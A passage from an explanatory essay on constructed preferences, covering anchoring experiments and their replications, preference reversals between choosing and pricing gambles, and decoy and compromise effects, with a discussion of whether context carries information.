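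The scans may partly explain the discount in people's prices. Cross and colleagues found that the same prefrontal regions tracked the value of single items and of pairs. In the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, activity followed an option's value relative to others of its kind more closely than its value in dollars. A single snack and a pair each worth four dollars could therefore produce quite different responses, because four dollars is high for a single snack and low for a pair. It remains unclear whether this rescaling causes the discount.

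Memory can also raise the value people place on an option without supplying any useful facts about it. In *Influences of familiarity and recollection on value-based decision-making* (Vaidya, Castillo and colleagues, 2025), participants saw 256 photographs of scenes, half of them once and half three times. Each photograph appeared in one quarter of the screen. Later, each photograph came with a choice between $2 for certain and a bet on winning $5. The chance of winning was 10%, 40%, 60% or 90%, depending on the quarter where the photograph had appeared. The 44 people in the first experiment bet more often when a photograph felt familiar, even if they had never seen it before. They remembered very little about the positions, picking the right quarter for 29% of the photographs they had seen once and 32% of those they had seen three times, when guessing would give 25%.

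It was partly sensible for participants to avoid betting on photographs they thought were new, because a photograph that really was new had no quarter. But when a photograph felt familiar and people also remembered it in a high-paying quarter, the familiarity and the memory each had a stronger effect on betting. Vaidya and colleagues had instead expected familiarity to matter less when people remembered something more relevant. People may value a new option less simply because they don't recognise it.

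### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people have definite prices in mind at all. They used an anchor, a number that people consider before valuing something and that pulls their valuation towards it. In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People who saw higher numbers then gave higher estimates, though they could see that the number was random.

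In the first experiment, 55 business students looked at six products with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay for it.

The students had a reason to answer honestly. If a student's stated maximum counted, the experimenters drew a price at random, and she bought the product at that price if it was no higher than her maximum. Her answer affected whether she bought the product but not what she paid. If she overstated her maximum, she might have to pay more than the product was worth to her, and if she understated it, she might miss a price she would have been happy to pay. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, and most of the later experiments use it too.

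Here are the average maximum prices for students whose social security numbers were in the lowest and highest fifths of the class:

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Better wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

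Students with high numbers offered 2 to 3.5 times as much as those with low numbers. Each fifth contains only about eleven students, so the averages are rough. But the correlation between number and price was statistically significant for every product, ranging from 0.32 to 0.52.

Yet over 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they could rank similar products without knowing how much each was worth to them. These comparisons are easy because one product in each pair is plainly superior. The order looks less secure across categories. On average, the lowest fifth offered more for the chocolates than for the trackball, and the highest fifth offered less for the chocolates than for the trackball, although with so few students this could be chance.

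### A range, a first choice and a precedent

Ariely and colleagues call this combination of orderly differences and a movable starting point coherent arbitrariness. In their explanation, a shopper has a range of acceptable prices rather than the single value that standard theory assumes. Say her range is $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. She would buy the ordinary bottle at $3 and refuse it at $40. At $25, which is within her range, she could answer either way, and she happens to say yes. That answer becomes a precedent, so she will now price the ordinary bottle at $25 or more and the better bottle higher still.

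A shopper who remembers her earlier answers and respects transitivity will never contradict herself, so her choices will look as if they came from a fixed ordering. When people buy less of something as its price rises, economists often take this as evidence of such an ordering, but Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that people who choose at random within their budgets would do the same.

The model does not specify how she makes the first choice, which matters because her answer affects the amount she names next. Suppose her range is $5 to $30 and, after answering the first question, she names the middle of the remaining range. If the question mentioned $10, a yes leaves $10 to $30 and she names $20, while a no leaves $5 to $10 and she names $7.50. If the question mentioned $25, she names $27.50 after a yes and $15 after a no.

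If she has no idea what to say and is equally likely to accept or refuse at either price, her average valuation is $13.75 after the $10 question and $21.25 after the $25 question. Each extra dollar in the anchor raises her average valuation by fifty cents. If she is instead appropriately sensitive to the price, accepting 80% of the time at $10 and 20% of the time at $25, her average is $17.50 after either question. This is the middle of her original range, so the anchor has no effect. An anchor outside the range has no effect either, because her answer doesn't rule out any price she was still considering.

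In this version of the model, anchors should matter most when people have a wide range of acceptable prices and their first answer hardly depends on the price offered. Ariely and colleagues found first answers that hardly varied with price in one of their later experiments. After hearing an unpleasant sound, 55% of one group said they would listen again for 10 cents, and 73% of another group said they would for 90 cents. The difference was not statistically significant.

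### Experiments with an unpleasant sound

A student who prices wine may be unsure what the wine is like, or may know what it costs in shops. The remaining experiments avoided both problems by asking people to price something they had just experienced that has no market price.

In the second experiment, 132 people listened to thirty seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. The experimenters asked some whether they would hypothetically repeat it for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and did not ask the rest. Everyone then went through three durations of the sound (10, 30 and 60 seconds) three times, naming the smallest payment they would accept for each. The average was 59.60 cents after the high anchor, 39.82 cents after the low anchor and 43.87 cents with no anchor. The gap between the low anchor and no anchor could easily be chance, so the effect came from the high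 anchor. People given the high anchor priced themselves out of more trials and earned $1.53 on average, against $2.16 for those given the low one.

People again asked for more money for longer durations, about 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 cents for thirty and 66 cents for sixty. The ratios between these prices were much the same in all three groups, but the groups' prices did not move closer together over the nine trials.

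The third experiment raised the stakes tenfold and used part of each person's social security number as the anchor, so that nobody could reasonably take it as a hint about the danger of the noise. The 90 students priced sounds of 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it $5.76.

The order of the sounds had a striking effect. Half the students started with the shortest sound and half with the longest:

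| Duration | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The opening prices, $3.78 and $5.16, are fairly close, although one is for a sound six times as long. Students then adjusted upwards or downwards from these prices, and the two groups ended far apart. The model implies this result if people don't know what the first sound is worth but do know that a longer one is worse.

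Bidding in a market did not remove the anchor's effect. In the fourth experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid to be paid for listening to the sound. The three lowest bidders heard it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. For a minute of the sound, bids averaged 67 cents in groups with a 10-cent anchor and $2.11 in groups with a one-dollar anchor. Bids within each group became more alike over the nine rounds, but because all members of a group had seen the same anchor, they converged on a price that reflected it.

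The fifth experiment tested whether the first anchor has a special role. Forty-four students priced three different sounds of similar unpleasantness, after hypothetical offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, or the same offers in reverse. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three numbers, but students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63. Their answers about the first sound had carried over to a different sound two trials later. The order should not have mattered if people had treated the anchors as information, and the students who had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more if the latest anchor had dominated.

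The anchors did not affect every judgment of the noise. At the end of the third experiment, students ranked it against ten everyday annoyances. On average, they found it a little less annoying than missing a bus by a few seconds, and their anchors had no detectable effect on its rank. In the fifth experiment, students chose between thirty seconds of the sound and thirty seconds with a finger in a painfully tight vise. The anchor had no significant effect on this choice either, though with 44 students the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

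In the sixth experiment, the anchor shifted the rate at which people traded one experience for another, even though no money was involved. Fifty-nine people at Berkeley first considered whether they would rather drink a cup of vinegar mixed with a sports drink or listen to the noise. The noise would last one minute for half of them and three minutes for the others. They then said how long they would listen to the noise to avoid various amounts of the drink. The average limit was 82 seconds after the one-minute question and 162 seconds after the three-minute question. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid a larger drink. The result is evidence against the idea that people have a sound ranking of experiences and are merely bad with money.

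### Not knowing whether an experience is good or bad

In all these experiments, people at least knew that the wine was good and the noise was bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people always know if an experience is good or bad. The title refers to Mark Twain's character, who persuades his friends to pay him to let them whitewash a fence.

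At Berkeley, 146 students heard that their professor, Ariely, would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for fifteen minutes. Half were asked whether, hypothetically, they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if they were paid $2. Only 3% of the first group said they would pay, while 59% of the second said they would attend if paid. All the students then learnt that the reading was free. In the first group, 35% wanted to hear when and where it would take place, compared with 8% in the second.

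In a second experiment, at MIT, students priced readings of one, three and six minutes. Those who had first considered paying $10 offered to pay for the readings, while those who had first considered receiving $10 demanded payment. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that coherent arbitrariness extends to whether people see an experience as good or bad. The students who had considered receiving money had to state the least they would accept, so the question already implied that the reading was a burden.

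The third experiment fixed this. The students first heard a minute of the poem. Those whose social security number ended in an odd digit considered being paid that many dollars to attend, and those with an even digit considered paying it. Both questions were on the same page, so everyone could see that chance had decided which one they answered. Then they all filled in the same scale, from being paid $10 to paying $10. Among the students who had considered paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of the others.

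The average valuation was negative in both groups, at −$1.13 for students who had considered paying and −$4.46 for those who had considered being paid, so most people in each group probably still saw the reading as something to avoid. But the opening question changed whether a sizeable minority valued it positively or negatively. The size of the digit had no effect. The students also had a motive to seem reluctant, because the form was supposed to show whether the professor would need to pay people to come, but this applied equally to both groups.

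Ariely and colleagues chose the reading because it was ambiguous. They accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad, but suggest that many important choices are more like the reading. A holiday with good meals, screaming children and money worries is hard to classify as good or bad overall, and so is a job or a move abroad.

### How well the anchoring results hold up

Independent replications of the anchoring experiments deserve more weight than the original figures, because journals have retracted two other papers that Ariely co-wrote and attached expressions of concern to two more, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. The second retraction came in September 2026, when *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch after other researchers published evidence that somebody had tampered with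 the data. Ariely has said that the 2002 data cannot be trusted and that it will take time to find out what happened. None of these notices concerns the anchoring experiments.

Experiments disagree about whether seeing an arbitrary number changes the prices people put on things. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reported four experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer gave each student a random number from 0 to 99, and the students then priced six items. They priced ordinary products as sellers in two experiments and as buyers in another, and priced lottery tickets as sellers in the remaining one. For products, the correlations between number and price were mostly close to zero. In the buying experiment, students with the highest fifth of numbers offered less on average than those with the lowest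 fifth for five of the six products. For lottery tickets, no correlation was above 0.082.

A plausible explanation for the lottery result is that people could work out a price without relying on the anchor. A ticket with an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50, which is easy to calculate and was exactly the median price. In an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, people priced a hypothetical lottery with a 17% chance of $287 and an 83% chance of $18.50. That value is much harder to work out in one's head, and the correlation between people's prices and the anchor was 0.45.

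Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested two possible reasons why the results for products differed. People might treat their social security number as meaningful in a way that they don't treat a computer's random number, and business students in a class might behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory. Yoon and colleagues varied both factors with 116 students, and neither made a significant difference. With another 82 students, they varied whether they presented the task as a class exercise or an experiment, which also made no significant difference. Anchoring appeared throughout both studies.

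| Experiment | People | What they priced | Correlation with anchor | Highest fifth's price ÷ lowest fifth's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Products, as buyers | 0.32 to 0.52 | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Products, as buyers | Close to 0 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 108 | Lotteries, as sellers | −0.08 to 0.08 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first study | 116 | Products and dinners, as buyers | 0.12 to 0.41 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
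| Yoon and colleagues, second study | 82 | Products and dinners, as buyers | 0.13 to 0.46 | 1.3 to 2.2 |

In a third study, with 216 students, each product had its own random anchor, so people no longer copied out the same number repeatedly. Half of the students also recalled what they had last paid for something similar, but this did not significantly change the anchor's effect.

Yoon and colleagues then combined the results for thirty items from five sets of data, including the original experiment and the unsuccessful replication. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27, so the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's prices. Across their three studies, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the stated price by 19 to 26 cents. At the middle of this range, asking someone about $60 instead of $20 before she prices a keyboard would add about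 nine dollars to her answer. This is a substantial amount, since the students in the first study offered $43 for the keyboard on average, but it is much smaller than the threefold differences in the original experiment.

The effect was larger when the anchors covered prices that people might plausibly pay. In the first study, about nine in ten students valued the chocolates at less than $25, so the $25 and $75 anchors were both implausibly high for most of them. For the keyboard, two thirds of the students' valuations fell between the same two anchors. The correlation was 0.12 for the chocolates and 0.26 for the keyboard. The model of acceptable ranges implies this difference, since a price outside someone's range shouldn't affect her valuation. The anchors in the Los Angeles experiment overlapped least with plausible prices, which may explain part of its null result, but Yoon and colleagues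 found that it could not explain all of it.

In the best-known attempt to repeat an experiment with the unpleasant sound, Maniadis, Tufano and List found that people with the 50-cent anchor asked for about 29% more than people with the 10-cent anchor. The difference was roughly half the original and not statistically significant (p = 0.253), and they treated this as a failure to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, objected that the result was too imprecise to support that conclusion. Measured as a percentage, it was compatible both with no effect and with an effect much larger than the original. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to push them down, and rounding to the nearest five cents would hide small differences.

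The objection is right that the experiment cannot show that anchoring is absent, but the experiment gives some evidence that the effect is smaller than it first seemed. The difference between the groups, divided by the spread of the prices, was 0.94 in the original experiment and 0.26 in the new one, where the 95% confidence interval reaches only to 0.64. Uri and colleagues also argue that the original results are too strong for selective reporting to explain, though their analysis takes the data as given.

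Anchoring therefore seems to occur with many consumer products, at perhaps half the strength of the original experiment or less. It seems strongest where a wide range of prices would be reasonable, and it is weak or absent for simple lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Alevy and colleagues in which buyers of peanuts and collectible sports cards showed no anchoring. It is unclear whether anchoring affects sellers more than buyers, because experiments have produced opposite results.

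Most of this evidence concerns kinds of things that people have bought before. A keyboard or a box of chocolates may be a new option, but few of its properties are new to a student. The ferry's rocking is more like the scream or the poetry reading, and the independent evidence for such experiences is weaker. Tufano tried to anchor people's prices for a bad-tasting liquid and found no effect, the repetition of the sound experiment was inconclusive, and the poetry experiments come from the original team. The replications have so far supported the effect mainly for ordinary shopping, although anchors might be expected to matter most for unfamiliar experiences, where people's ranges should be widest.

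## How a new way of posing the choice changes the ranking

Procedure invariance requires the commuter to rank cycling and the bus the same way whether she chooses between them or tells her employer how much money a month of each is worth to her. Psychologists have mostly tested this requirement with gambles, because an experimenter can state a gamble's odds and prizes exactly.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

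Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In earlier work, the two psychologists had found that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the probabilities, while the prices they put on gambles depended mainly on the amounts of money. The psychologists therefore expected many people to choose the P bet, which has a high probability of winning, but to put a higher price on the $ bet, which has a large prize.

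In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the P bet, 127 of the students put the higher price on the $ bet. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether they were reversed or consistent, so they were not simply indifferent.

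Here are the results of all three experiments, together with a later one in a casino:

| Experiment | People | Stakes | Of P bet choices, $ bet priced higher | Of $ bet choices, P bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, selling prices | 173 | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second, buying prices | 66 | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third, selling prices | 14 | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets | 44 | Real | 81% | 10% |

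The second experiment asked for the most that people would pay to play each bet. Buying prices produced fewer reversals, which makes sense because people ask for more as sellers than they offer as buyers, and as sellers they had overpriced the $ bets by $3.56 on average. Buying prices are also a weaker test. Paying for a bet leaves the buyer with less money whether she wins or loses, so someone who maximises expected utility could choose one bet and still offer more for the other, but she could not choose one and ask a higher selling price for the other.

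Careless answers would also produce reversals, but in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have one true preference but sometimes report the opposite by mistake, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing. The model fitted none of the three experiments. The fit was closest when people were assumed to truly prefer each bet half the time, but then the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common. In the first experiment, the kind Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted made up 42.5% of all responses and the opposite kind 3.1%.

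Students in the third experiment could correct careless answers, because they made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Lichtenstein and Slovic include an interview transcript from a student who chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He priced the near-certain bet at 400 points each time, and the other at 500, 650 and 550.

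The researchers interviewed eleven of the students and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after the interviewer explained how someone could exploit their answers to take their points. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. One student said he assessed the $ bet differently when he saw it alone, because he was no longer comparing it with anything.

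Students playing for small sums might not take such questions seriously, so the next experiment took place at the Four Queens Casino. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) had a professional dealer run the game on a balcony there, with a roulette wheel and a computer screen. The 44 players who finished at least one game included seven casino dealers, a sheep rancher and a mathematician. They staked their own money, and the largest loss was $82.75.

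Half of the casino bets were unfavourable, and players chose the less bad of two, then said what they would pay to avoid playing each one. Of those who chose the $ bet, with its small chance of a large loss, 76% then offered more to avoid it than to avoid the P bet. This figure leaves out about a third of the pairs, mostly because players gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. The unfavourable bets help to rule out a simpler explanation of the main result, that players who enjoy gambling quoted high prices for good bets to keep them. The same motive would have made reversals less common with bad bets.

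The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in wealth, and checked whether people were bargaining. The reversals persisted and seemed more common with payment than without it, though later work has questioned the measure behind that comparison. Collins and James (2015) also describe the phenomenon as robust to Grether and Plott's changes of method.

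### Inconsistent prices or circular preferences

Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4. If she values each bet exactly as much as the price she gives it, her preferences form a cycle. She finds $4 as good as the P bet, prefers the P bet to the $ bet, finds the $ bet as good as $6, and prefers $6 to $4. So either her preferences violate transitivity, or at least one of her prices doesn't match what she would choose.

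In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell these apart. They added a sure amount between the two prices, here $5, and asked people to choose between it and each bet. There are four possible patterns of answers:

| $5 or the P bet? | $5 or the $ bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $ bet | Her choices are circular |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the $ bet |
| P bet | $ bet | She underpriced the P bet |
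| P bet | $5 | She did both |

In the second row, for example, she said that the $ bet was worth $6 to her but gave it up for $5. Her three choices are still transitive, since she ranks the $5 first, the P bet second and the $ bet third.

Slovic reports that between 40% and 50% of the responses were reversals. Only 10% of these came from circular choices, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two thirds of all the reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to match the person's choices, not that the choices are right and the price wrong. The result still narrows the problem, because most of these people's choices would fit a single ordering if they had never named a price.

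### Why the question changes the weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the high prices by proposing that people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss. This resembles the anchoring of prices on irrelevant numbers, except that the anchor is part of the bet. A small adjustment from $4 is enough for the P bet, but the $ bet requires a large one from $16, and people stop too soon. The researchers' second experiment supports this. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more often people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes barely correlated with which bet they chose (−0.03). Differences in the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

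A more general explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gains weight when people must respond in the same units. A price is in dollars and so is a prize, whereas a probability takes extra effort to convert into dollars. Slovic describes several tests of this idea:

- Prizes such as a week's pass to the cinemas in town are not in dollars, so they should produce fewer reversals. The rate fell from 41% with money to 24% with such prizes.
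- The same pattern should appear without any risk. People chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and 74% took the earlier payment. But 75% put a higher cash price on the later one, and more than half reversed their preference.
- People who reversed should look at the prizes more when pricing. A computer that recorded what people looked at showed that they did, while people who were consistent divided their time much the same way in both tasks.

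Since reversals persisted with the cinema passes, compatibility with dollars is probably not the only cause. Another is the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute gains weight when people choose. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to compare two road safety programmes. Programme X cost $55 million and saved more lives, while programme Y cost less per life saved. Of those asked to choose, 67% took X. Others saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who writes that X would match Y at $40 million should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the second group favoured X.

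A likely reason is that "it saves more lives" is a simple justification that doesn't require people to decide how much money a life is worth. Filling in a missing number forces them to make that trade-off. With bets, the two effects act in the same direction if people regard the probability of winning as the more important attribute.

The weighted scores that placed the tram in the commuter's ranking can show how this produces a reversal. Suppose the P bet scores 9 for probability and 3 for its prize, and the $ bet scores 3 and 8. If, in choices, probability has a weight of 0.6 and the prize 0.4, the P bet is worth 6.6 and the $ bet 5.0. If those weights are swapped in pricing, the P bet is worth 5.4 and the $ bet 6.0. A new bet that scores 5 and 7 would come second by the choice weights, at 5.8, and first by the pricing weights, at 6.2. So if an observer infers someone's weights from her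 preferences among familiar options and uses them to predict how she will rank a new one, the prediction will depend on whether the weights came from her choices or her prices.

Slovic takes such results as evidence that people construct important or unfamiliar preferences while answering, rather than reading them off a "master list". They do this by starting from an anchor, relying on the most important attribute, ignoring small differences, or looking for reasons that make one option seem better in every respect. In one experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed in this way. Slovic argues that the surveys economists often use to price environmental improvements partly create the values they report. He favours doing this openly, with a method that helps people combine their concerns. David Krantz,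 whom he quotes, goes further and suggests that people may have nothing to maximise, because they have many goals without a common measure.

The bets alone don't establish so much, because if inflated prices for $ bets cause most reversals, a defender of fixed orderings can discard the prices and rely on choices. The road safety result is harder to dismiss this way, because the choices there seem to give extra weight to whichever attribute is easier to justify. Choices can also depend on which other options are available.

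### Adding a third option

Suppose you can have dinner at restaurant A, which has five stars and is a 25-minute drive away, or at restaurant B, which has four stars and is 15 minutes away. Then you learn of restaurant C, which is also 15 minutes away but has only one star. B dominates C, because C is worse than B in one respect and better in none, but A does not, because C is closer than A. Researchers call C an asymmetrically dominated option, or a decoy.

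Hardly anyone should want the decoy, C, so it should not affect the choice between A and B. But when researchers offered people in Britain these options, 33% preferred B to A without C, and 63% did when C was included. This could not happen if everyone chose the option they ranked highest in a fixed ordering, apart from ties and chance differences between the groups. Anyone who picked B from all three restaurants would rank it above A, and so would also pick it from the original two. Adding an option could therefore take customers away from B but not bring it new ones, a condition called regularity.

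Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, discovered the decoy effect with 153 business students and six kinds of product. One car's share, for example, rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the favoured options' share fell only from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suggest that students repeated their earlier answers. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for large effects comes from comparing different people.

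Huber and colleagues list several possible causes of the decoy effect. A one-star restaurant may make the gap between four stars and five look small. People may compare the options in pairs and notice that B clearly beats one of the others, or they may base their choice on the only easy comparison. They may also infer from the decoy that somebody likes that sort of restaurant.

The compromise effect can occur without a dominated option. A shopper choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one may be more likely to take the mid-priced one if the shop adds an expensive one. Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, explain this by supposing that people compare each option with the others and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. Suppose the cheap, mid-priced and expensive cameras score 3, 6 and 9 for quality and 9, 6 and 3 for cheapness, and disadvantages count double. With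 only the cheap and mid-priced cameras on offer, each has an advantage of 3 and a disadvantage of 3 that counts as 6, so they tie at −3. When the shop adds the expensive camera, the mid-priced one scores −3 against each of the others, for a total of −6. The cheap and expensive cameras each score −3 against the mid-priced one and −6 against each other, for a total of −9, so the mid-priced camera ranks first.

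Options that are no longer on offer can still affect a choice. Simonson and Tversky had students choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs. One student, drawn at random, would receive the gift she had chosen. In the first few choices, an extra coupon cost some students $5 in cash and others $15. All the students then made the same two choices, in which a coupon cost $10. On average, 73% of those who had seen the $5 rate took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen the $15 rate.

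Several attempts to replicate the decoy effect have failed, and the effect often disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a room instead of reading a numerical quality rating. The compromise effect and the gift experiment don't depend on a dominated option, so these results are less direct evidence against them.

### Prices and lists of offers

The restaurant data come from *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, a paper in *Management Science* that reports 22 experiments. Another group of people stated the most they would pay for dinner at each restaurant. Without the decoy, only 2% of them would pay more for B than for A, compared with 6% when the decoy was included, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

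The paper reports the same contrast with other changes of context. When people chose between two macarons soon and three a week later, 43% preferred to wait. When the same choice was set almost a year in the future, 88% did. Among people who named prices instead, the figures were 76% and 88%. In another experiment, people either chose which of two lottery tickets to receive or imagined owning both and chose which to give up. One ticket had better odds and a much larger prize, but also a small chance of a loss. That ticket was preferred by 89% of people choosing which to receive, but by only 55% of those choosing which to give up. Among people who named prices, the figures were 91% and 92%.

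The proposed explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere, so they give less weight to the options in front of them. This should happen only if the options differ in something that affects market prices, such as star ratings. When the researchers varied whether the options differed in this way, the gap between choosing and pricing changed as they predicted.

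Stable prices are not necessarily more accurate. A third of the people who chose without a decoy preferred the nearer restaurant, but almost nobody would pay more for it, so the prices seem stable partly because people neglect the drive when they set them. Some of the percentages are also so close to 0 or 100 that a context effect could hardly show. A result about flats avoids this problem. When people rated how likely they were to choose each flat, a decoy raised the share favouring one of them from 52% to 73%. The share willing to pay more rent for that flat was 81% without the decoy and 77% with it. The ferry's rocking has no obvious market price, so the theory gives no reason to expect the commuter's prices to be steadier than her choices.

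A list of offers can also affect the result, even when each question is a choice between two options. To measure someone's attitude to risk, researchers often ask her to choose between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. They take the midpoint between the highest amount she rejects and the lowest she accepts as the gamble's value to her. They class her as risk-seeking if this value is above the gamble's average payoff and risk-averse if it is below.

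Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, varied only the sure amounts. For a 1% chance of winning £400, which pays £4 on average, one list ran £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400, with five of the seven sums above the average payoff. The other ran from 40p to £7.60 in equal steps, with three sums below £4 and three above. Each of the 240 participants saw either gains or losses and answered with both kinds of list. These are the shares of their answers that counted as risk-averse:

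| Gambles | Uneven list, low probability | Uneven list, high probability | Balanced list, all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 31% | 82% | 87% |
| Losses | 68% | 19% | 21% |

The uneven lists reproduced the famous finding that people seek risk when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and avoid it when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. With the balanced lists, probability made no significant difference. Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct their attitudes to risk during the task and that the pattern is an artefact of the uneven lists.

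The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first, because the lists could change the measurement without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose the gamble is worth £3 to someone. On the uneven list she rejects £2.70 and accepts £7.30, so her measured value is the midpoint, £5, and she counts as risk-seeking. On the balanced list she rejects £2.80 and accepts £4, so her measured value is £3.40 and she counts as risk-averse. This rounding may account for some of the change, and the list's effect on people's actual choices may account for the rest.

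### When the context carries information

Suppose the river ferry's timetable gives its rocking a score of 4. The commuter doesn't know whether that is a lot. She will probably conclude that the ferry is fairly steady if the only other boat on the river scores 9, and rough if that boat scores 1. Whether she takes the ferry or the bus may then depend on a boat she would never board. Her choice violates the rule that unchosen options should not matter, but she has learnt something relevant from the timetable.

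McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that many apparent reversals are of this kind. They agree that people construct preferences but deny that this makes the preferences incoherent. The usual tests require the same ranking in every context, which assumes that people learn nothing from the context. They propose testing instead whether the context changes people's beliefs reasonably and whether the change in preference matches the change in belief.

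Sher and McKenzie applied this test to two job candidates. One had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language. The other had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. In an earlier experiment with similar candidates, people who saw only one proposed a higher salary for the one with better grades, while people who saw both proposed more for the one with more experience. This apparent preference reversal could arise because someone who sees a single candidate can't tell whether 10 programs is many or few. Sher and McKenzie asked people who had seen one or both candidates to estimate the usual range of experience, and the estimates differed as expected. They then gave these estimates to new participants, who each judged a single candidate, and the same pattern of salaries appeared. The estimates were enough to produce the reversal without any change in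 how much people cared about grades.

Wording can carry information too. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and more likely to quote a treatment's survival rate if that rate is higher than the usual treatment's. So a patient who hears "90% survive" has some reason to think better of a treatment than one who hears "10% die". When researchers blocked such inferences, the effect of the wording shrank. People also treat the default, the option they will get if they do nothing, as a recommendation. This inference has some basis, since participants in one study who imagined setting policy were much more likely to make organ donation the default if they favoured donation themselves.

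Even circular choices can pass the test. Müller-Trede and colleagues made up three sound systems with fictitious attributes:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

System A beats system B on two attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Someone who sees only one pair at a time doesn't know how large these differences are, so it is reasonable to pick the system that wins on more attributes, which means choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. About a third of participants showed statistically significant circular patterns of choice. This reasoning defends their choices only if they had forgotten the earlier pairs, because anyone who kept all three systems in mind would have a single set of beliefs from which to rank them.

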